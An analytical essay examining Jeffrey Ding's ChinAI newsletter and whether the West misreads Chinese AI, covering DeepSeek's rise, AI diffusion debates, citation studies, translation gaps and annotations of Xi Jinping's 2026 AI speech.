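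"Years, not months" was therefore out of date within about nineteen months of publication. It was defensible as a description of 2023, given the lag Ding had measured for GPT-3, but he was wrong to treat that lag as a stable feature of Chinese AI. He also told the senators that the American lead "should endure", and so far it has. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, its researchers put the model three to six months behind the best systems, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judged the gap wider. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of coding and agentic tasks (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*), but this is only one benchmark.

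Some of the reasons Ding gave in 2023 have held up less well than the forecast itself. He expected censorship to steer Chinese companies away from public chatbots and towards business software. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, also thought censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. But DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies now run popular public chatbots. Ding also told *Asterisk* that open-source techniques, which speed up diffusion, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now", but Chinese laboratories went on to lead the world in open-weight models. His claim that they followed paths opened by Western laboratories has held up better, since OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked before DeepSeek built R1.

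ChinAI gave its readers very little warning of DeepSeek's rise. Its earliest confirmed coverage of the company dates from January 2025. In #295, on 13 January, Ding recommended an English-language blog post about V3. A week later, on what happened to be the day R1 came out, he published #296, *DeepSeek goes left, ModelBest goes right*, whose feature translation compared the two Chinese start-ups. He had profiled ModelBest in 2022, in #199, so he had been following promising Chinese laboratories, but not the most important one. On 27 January, as Nvidia's shares were falling, he sent out an Around the Horn issue in which no article had DeepSeek in its title.

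Ding could hardly have learned much about the company from his usual sources. According to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, China's own AI community rarely mentioned it before December 2024. The people with the most knowledge may be Chinese, as Ding bet when he founded ChinAI, but in this case most Chinese observers had overlooked the company too. His statement of the bet leaves out this limit.

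Ding followed on 3 February with *A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls* (#298), a response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei had argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the United States should keep advanced chips from China. Ding replied that he had been hearing since 2017 that such AI was two years away.

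Over the next seven weeks, he turned to what it took to run DeepSeek's models. In #301 he translated a test of 18 companies that offered R1 to the public, and in #303 he translated an article on Chinese chips that could not yet run the full version. #305 was about the rush to buy Nvidia's H20 chips. These topics were closer to his interest in diffusion than another ranking of models would have been.

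Ding returned to DeepSeek after it released V4. One of the two articles he translated for #356, *DeepSeek as Road Builder*, is titled "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". Three weeks later, #359 covered what Ding called DeepSeek's "Huawei-like" mission. These headlines differ sharply from the lesson of the Wu Dao example in 2023, which was that Chinese models get more attention than they deserve.

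### Is China slow to spread AI?

A growing number of analysts now think China's strength lies in spreading AI. ChinAI's readers met an early version of this argument in April 2025, when they chose an editorial from the *Beijing Cultural Review* by the widest margin in the history of Around the Horn. Marianne Lu of the research organisation RAND translated and analysed it in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* (issue #308). The editors claimed that DeepSeek's models had "rapidly entered sectors like education, healthcare, and manufacturing" because organisations could run them cheaply on their own premises. Ding thought some of the editorial's comparisons were "overly crude", and Leiphone's reporting later undercut the claim about rapid entry.

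Other evidence is harder to dismiss. MERICS described adoption of language models in China as high, although hardware problems were hindering wider deployment. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes how Beijing has made the "AI+ Initiative", a programme to embed AI in every sector, part of its plans for the next five years. The economist Diana Choyleva argued in August that China is deploying AI widely while pursuing the frontier (*China is betting on spreading AI*, 2026).

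Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese open-weight models had also been widely adopted around the world, but they were unsure whether the companies could turn this adoption into lasting businesses. Ding notes that Perplexity, an American AI company, offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Of the evidence above, only the MERICS finding and Choyleva's argument bear directly on Ding's diffusion deficit thesis, which is about whether Chinese firms, hospitals and factories get value from AI. A government plan shows what Beijing wants, and Beijing already had a plan in 2017. Foreign downloads of Qwen show that Chinese models are useful, but an American company that builds a product on Qwen is spreading AI through the American economy.

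Ding still marks the newsletter's anniversaries with a list of lessons, as he did in 2019, and published eight lessons in April 2026 (#353). He gave his fullest recent reply that May in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (#360), which disputed seven assumptions in a new Anthropic paper. The paper set out one scenario for 2028 in which the United States has a commanding lead, and another in which China has drawn level and authoritarian governments shape the technology. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic wanted democracies to defend their lead in computing power.

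Two of his objections concern diffusion. Anthropic had written that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answered that each of the more than ten general-purpose technologies he had studied in his historical research took decades to spread, and that electricity changed armed forces mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cited an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI. He asked how long an entire economy would need to make the same adjustment.

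Anthropic had also assumed that if Chinese models caught up, China would be better at putting them to use. Ding replied that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share. He gave no date for that figure, but it is close to the one in his 2023 testimony, which came from 2018. If it is the same figure, it cannot show what has happened since R1. He would have a much stronger case with a recent survey that asked Chinese and American firms the same questions about their use of AI. If such a survey found similar use and similar productivity gains in both countries, that would count heavily against the diffusion deficit.

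Whether the West overrates Chinese AI therefore depends on whether one measures the quality of the best models or adoption. Ding's 2023 view that the West does overrate it was wrong about the best models by early 2025, and anyone who had relied on it would have underrated China. His view may still be right about adoption, and Leiphone's reporting supports it, but most of his figures are too old to settle the question.

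In #360 Ding conceded "some validity" to the worry that Beijing would get early access to an AI that could find flaws in American software, since Chinese rules on reporting such flaws might require it. He also shared Anthropic's concern about AI surveillance, which he has covered since #29. But he mocked Amodei for moving his dates from 2026 to 2028 and accused Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. He did not discuss how the earlier claim of "years, not months" had held up.

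Ding's policy views depend on the slow timetable. If AI takes at least a decade to affect national power, export controls have time to backfire by pushing China to build its own advanced chips. If it takes two or three years, that risk matters much less, and so does a deficit that would take a decade to show up in growth figures. One reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book commented on #360 that Ding had not taken seriously the chance that AI would improve massively and quickly. AI has advanced very quickly since then, and the objection looks stronger now than it did in May.

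## Whether language explains Western misreadings

Readers raise objections like the one under #360 in ChinAI's comments, but nobody seems to have published a sustained critique of the newsletter. People who mention it in print mostly recommend it. Fortune (2019) called it "widely read among China and A.I. experts", and the *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people new to the subject, includes several issues. At least one volunteer has translated articles that Ding had only summarised in Around the Horn, including one about AI-generated fake news taking over a family group chat.

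The lack of critics is weak evidence that ChinAI gets things right. Some of its admirers are close to Ding. He commented on drafts of the reading list, and Siddiqui has written for ChinAI. Checking a long translation also takes hours and requires someone who reads both languages well.

The language asymmetry has been accepted just as readily. Karen Hao's article for *MIT Technology Review*, which brought Ding's five lessons to a wider audience on 10 April 2019, promptly became an example of this asymmetry, the first of the lessons. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had a Chinese version online by 2:23 the next morning, Beijing time. But that version, *美媒:你或许并不了解的中国人工智能现状* (Hao, 2019), changes one passage, the one Beijing would most dislike. In the English text, as The China Project quoted it, some Chinese security companies were "directly involved in the government's mass surveillance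 of Xinjiang". In the Chinese text, those companies take part in "domestic social governance", with no mention of Xinjiang or surveillance.

Two years later Anna Bernasek, a co-host of the McKinsey Global Institute's podcast, asked whether information about AI flowed as if through "a one-way mirror". Her co-host, Michael Chui, thought there was definitely an asymmetry. He told Ding that the institute's English reports turned up on the Chinese social network Weibo well before its official translations were ready. This is good anecdotal evidence, but it is the same kind Ding already had.

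### What citations show

Researchers have presumably at least heard of the papers they cite, so citations roughly show who follows whom. In *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022), Zhao, Gu and colleagues measured citations for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They started with 9,460 papers from 2012 to 2021 and kept 1,792 after removing those with no usable author information, those from multinational companies and those with authors in more than one region.

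| Papers from | Share of the sample | Share of citations made by the other country's papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 34% |
| China | 34% | 9% |

American researchers neglected Chinese papers more than Chinese researchers neglected American ones, as Ding would expect. But the neglect was mutual, which fits less well with his picture of Chinese researchers keeping up with everything American. NeurIPS papers are in English, so the language they were written in can't explain why Americans neglected the Chinese ones.

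The numbers are approximate. Zhao and colleagues had to discard 43 per cent of the papers because they lacked author information. They got that information from a Chinese company, so the remaining sample probably includes too many Chinese papers. The cited papers could also be older than the citing ones, from years when China published less.

Ding has offered another explanation for such gaps. He told Fortune that researchers outside China cite American papers and patents more often, and he took this as a sign that the Chinese work might be worse. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, a 2023 paper, similarly reports that Chinese AI research gets half or less of its citations from abroad, while American research gets more than half. Neither comparison can show whether foreign researchers cite Chinese work less because they overlook it or because it is worse.

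The best attempt to separate language from other explanations is in chemistry. In *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) matched papers by elite chemists in China with papers of similar quality by elite chemists in other countries, excluding the United States. American researchers were 28 per cent less likely to cite the Chinese papers. The gap was half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, and there was no gap for chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China. Papers from Germany and Switzerland, where few people speak English at home either, got slightly more American citations than expected.

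The papers were all in English-language journals, so this too is a discount on Chinese work that Americans could read. Personal connections seem to explain part of the discount, though chemists who trained in America may also write better English. Qiu and colleagues speculated in an LSE blog post that retraction scandals had made foreigners doubt Chinese results. Their study left out journals published in Chinese, which almost nobody outside China cites, so Chinese chemistry as a whole is probably neglected even more. It is unknown whether Chinese AI research faces a discount of the same size.

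Language could explain more of the gap in patents, because Chinese patents are written in Chinese. According to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese ones less than other American patents do. The imbalance is greatest in algorithms and data-intensive fields and smaller in hardware. A language barrier should affect hardware patents just as much, so American leadership in algorithms seems a likelier explanation. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in papers across all of science, with China citing American research far more than the United States cites Chinese research.

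These studies show that Americans overlook Chinese work even after its authors have put it into English, so translation alone would not fix the problem. None of the studies covers the journalism, essays and think-tank reports that Ding mostly translates.

In 2019 Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are 'Isolated'* reported that China published 24 per cent of the world's AI papers from 2013 to 2017, against 17 per cent for the United States. Maria de Kleijn of the publisher Elsevier blamed the researchers' isolation partly on the language barrier. Paper counts also depend on which databases one searches, since some papers exist only in Chinese. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) added CNKI, the main Chinese-language database of scholarship, so its analysts could count AI research with and without it.

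The popular charts based on CSET's data have since lost some of that coverage. In October 2025, Our World in Data described the data in *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* as covering papers in English and Chinese. By April 2026, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* covered only papers with an English title or abstract, and Our World in Data warned that many Chinese journals were missing. Even a full count of the papers English readers cannot see would not show how many of them those readers would want to see.

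### Two experts who read Chinese and disagree with Ding

If ignorance of Chinese sources caused the errors, people who read those sources should broadly agree. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang managed the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material before moving to CSET. They read Chinese sources for a living, and they disagree with Ding about the threat from China.

In their December 2023 *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang questioned the argument that America was far enough ahead to slow down for safety's sake. They cited the *Foreign Affairs* article by Toner, Xiao and Ding as an example and called the argument reasonable, but doubted that the lead would last. Their evidence included Ding and Xiao's own study, which had found the best Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones.

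They also argued that China excels at applying AI, whereas Ding sees a diffusion deficit, and that it could acquire whatever technology it lacked, legally or illegally. Finally, they argued that China was funding routes to human-level AI other than language models. That September, Hannas (2023) had counted some 30 Chinese laboratories and centres working on "brain-inspired" AI in *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary*, and had called it misguided to assume that China would always lag in machine learning.

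Hannas and Chang were closer to the truth about language models than the claim of "years, not months". R1 came out thirteen months after their comments to the Senate. The unusual routes they wanted Washington to watch have mattered much less so far, because the Chinese models that caught up are language models built in broadly the same way as American ones.

Ding and his critics at CSET agree that Americans neglect Chinese sources. Hannas and Chang put the number of American analysts qualified to follow Chinese science and technology in Chinese at "probably fewer than 100", against some 100,000 people in China who monitor foreign work. But Hannas and Chang thought this neglect, along with national hubris, led Americans to underrate China, while Ding thought it led them to overrate it. Ignorance of the sources cannot explain the direction of the error in both cases, so there must be another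 cause, such as what people already believed or stood to gain.

A defender of Ding could reply that reading the sources did narrow the disagreement. Both sides accepted that Chinese language models were behind in 2023, and argued about how long that would last and how much it mattered. People who knew nothing about Chinese laboratories' work would have had more to disagree about, but the remaining questions were the ones that mattered for policy.

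### What English readers could have known about DeepSeek

ChinaFile describes DeepSeek as "hitherto obscure" when it released R1 in January 2025. Its obscurity was not due to a lack of information in English. DeepSeek wrote its technical papers in English, including the December 2024 report on V3. In November 2024, ChinaTalk published an English translation of a long interview that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given to a Chinese business outlet in July. The interview covered the price war that an earlier DeepSeek model had set off in China. Liang said he was aiming for artificial general intelligence and that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

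An investor who read that translation would have known two months before the crash what DeepSeek wanted and what was holding it back. The timing of the crash is even harder to attribute to language, because DeepSeek released R1 with a paper in English a week before Nvidia's shares plunged.

Later that year, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, whose members follow AI closely, collected failed forecasts about China. It quoted Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who had seen "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation two years earlier. One commenter attributed the errors mainly to how little AI research had come out of China until recently. Another remembered expecting some Chinese laboratory to "appear from nowhere", without knowing which, and thought almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before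 V3. Translation would have helped the second commenter only if someone had chosen to translate material about the right laboratory.

Ding had complained about this sort of inattention years before. In ChinAI #144, *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, he made fun of commentators who generalised about Chinese attitudes to AI, and he suggested they read the English translations.

Inattention in both countries explains more of the surprise over DeepSeek than language does, since most Chinese readers, who faced no language barrier, also failed to see the company coming. The case for the language explanation is still stronger than these examples suggest. English readers ignored DeepSeek partly because nothing they usually read mentioned it, and a language barrier can keep a company out of the papers even after somebody has translated its founder. A single interview in a specialist newsletter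 doesn't make a company widely known the way repeated coverage in the national press does.

### Money, access and official statements

Ding always acknowledged that some people exaggerate Chinese AI on purpose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives many examples. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of a 2024 California AI safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, and used China to support every proposal.

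Translation can help by making claims easier to check. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. But translating the 2017 plan promptly did not stop the exaggeration.

Self-interest does not fully explain the misreadings either. People in Washington and Silicon Valley were already talking a lot about a race with China in 2024, yet R1 still came as a shock. Lobbyists had persuaded people that China was dangerous, but had not made them curious about which Chinese companies were doing good work.

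Few Westerners who write about Chinese AI can talk to the people building it. *Topology of "China AI"*, by the blogger afraw, describes a tour that several American technology writers organised for themselves. During the tour, afraw met an engineer from a large Chinese company in Shenzhen who reads X in the mornings and debates on LessWrong. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) offers observations from Shanghai's World AI Conference to correct views formed at a distance.

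Some of the best conversations are never made public. *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, relayed a rebuttal of Dario Amodei's DeepSeek essay from WeChat groups used by leading Chinese engineers and investors. Its writer thought Amodei's essay might have received more attention in China than in America. Ding could not have found the WeChat messages with his method because they weren't public.

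Ding can, however, rely on Chinese reporters' access. LatePost's journalists went to the factory and timed the robot, and Ding's readers got the result, though they couldn't ask follow-up questions. For most purposes, reading such reporting is a reasonable substitute for a trip to Shenzhen, particularly because companies choose what to show foreign visitors.

A reader can understand a Chinese official's statements perfectly and still misjudge what the government is doing. Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. But ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report from June 2026 that the government plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on national computing infrastructure for AI. Building infrastructure is different from handing it to one laboratory, but anyone who relied only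 on the official AI+ plan would miss the planned spending. Much of the evidence about what officials do is in the Chinese trade press, so the language gap explains this kind of misreading fairly well.

### Is the gap closing?

Ding told McKinsey Global Institute in 2021 that once the language asymmetry was gone, there would be "no use for me". He thought the gap was closing "a little bit". More reporters could read Chinese, and CSET was publishing reports with 30-page appendices of translated excerpts. Chui, who interviewed him, still saw a "massive asymmetry", and Ding agreed that far more was translated from English into Chinese than the other way.

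English readers now have many more sources. ChinaTalk publishes translations and interviews, and Tony Peng's newsletter Recode China AI follows Chinese companies and their models. ETO, a CSET project, runs Scout, a searchable feed that summarizes Chinese technology news briefly in English and offers email alerts. Scout's selection for May to July 2026 has 29 items, including a Leiphone report that big Chinese companies were buying export-controlled Nvidia chips directly instead of through intermediaries.

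Fourteen of the 29 items come from a single electronics website, EEFocus, so Scout depends on favourite sources at least as much as Ding does. Its brevity also causes problems, as when one item repeats a Chinese site's claim that DeepSeek's V4 has "comparable performance to GPT-5.5 on many tasks". DeepSeek's own researchers had admitted that V4 trailed the best systems. In this case, an English reader with access to a Chinese article could have learned less than one who had read DeepSeek's paper.

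Machine translation has changed the language gap more than any newsletter has. Ding addressed its weaknesses in early 2024 in ChinAI #258, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, by translating an essay from the *Financial Times*'s Chinese site. The essayist, a professional translator, had been arguing online with someone who believed that growing up bilingual delays children's speech. This person cited an abstract that began by saying there was "limited evidence" for such a delay, and took that to mean there was some evidence, though not much. In academic English, the phrase usually means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. The translator tried the sentence in Google Translate and ChatGPT, and both made the same mistake in fluent Chinese.

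AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the example doesn't show how often they make such mistakes now. It is still useful because a person made the mistake first, and made it going from English into Chinese, the direction in which information is supposed to flow freely. The person arguing about bilingual children had found the right paper and could read every word, but took it to mean the opposite because they didn't know how academics use the phrase.

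### Knowing what the words mean

Chinese political language is full of phrases that translation alone does not explain. Wagner and colleagues warn that machine translation cannot tell a reader why an official chose a particular word, and that Beijing's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in important ways. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, showed how much a reader can miss even with an official English text. His *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) adds 29 notes to the official English text of Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference.

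Several misreadings concern control. Xi wanted AI to be "secure and controllable", which a Californian safety researcher would probably read as a promise to keep AI under human control. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s "controllable" referred vaguely to the Chinese state's control over its own technology. Concern about losing human control appeared in Chinese policy in the early 2020s, and officials now also use the word for industrial systems that might go wrong. Xi's mention of "emergency response systems" is also easy to misread, because China's first technical document on emergencies in generative AI was mostly about forbidden or harmful content.

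Elsewhere in the speech, Xi did use the standard phrase for keeping AI under human control, which Sheehan traces to a set of ethical norms from 2021. Xi ended with a call to keep refining measures against "loss of control". Sheehan found this striking in a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign business, but cautioned that the phrase does not necessarily mean loss of *human* control.

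Some notes depend on knowing what Xi might have said, which even the best translation cannot provide. He encouraged open-source AI in one line, much as in 2023, and a newcomer would read that as an endorsement. Sheehan had expected more, because free models are China's best selling point abroad, so he did not treat the line as a firm commitment.

Sheehan used Anthropic's Claude to translate the sentence about loss of control more literally, and supplied the history himself. He called his notes a first draft, and one of them contains a slip. In the official English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security", and Sheehan glosses the Chinese phrase behind it as "equal emphasis on safety and security". The phrase, *fazhan yu anquan bingzhong* (发展与安全并重), means equal emphasis on development and security. A reader who had only the English would think that Xi was putting safety first.
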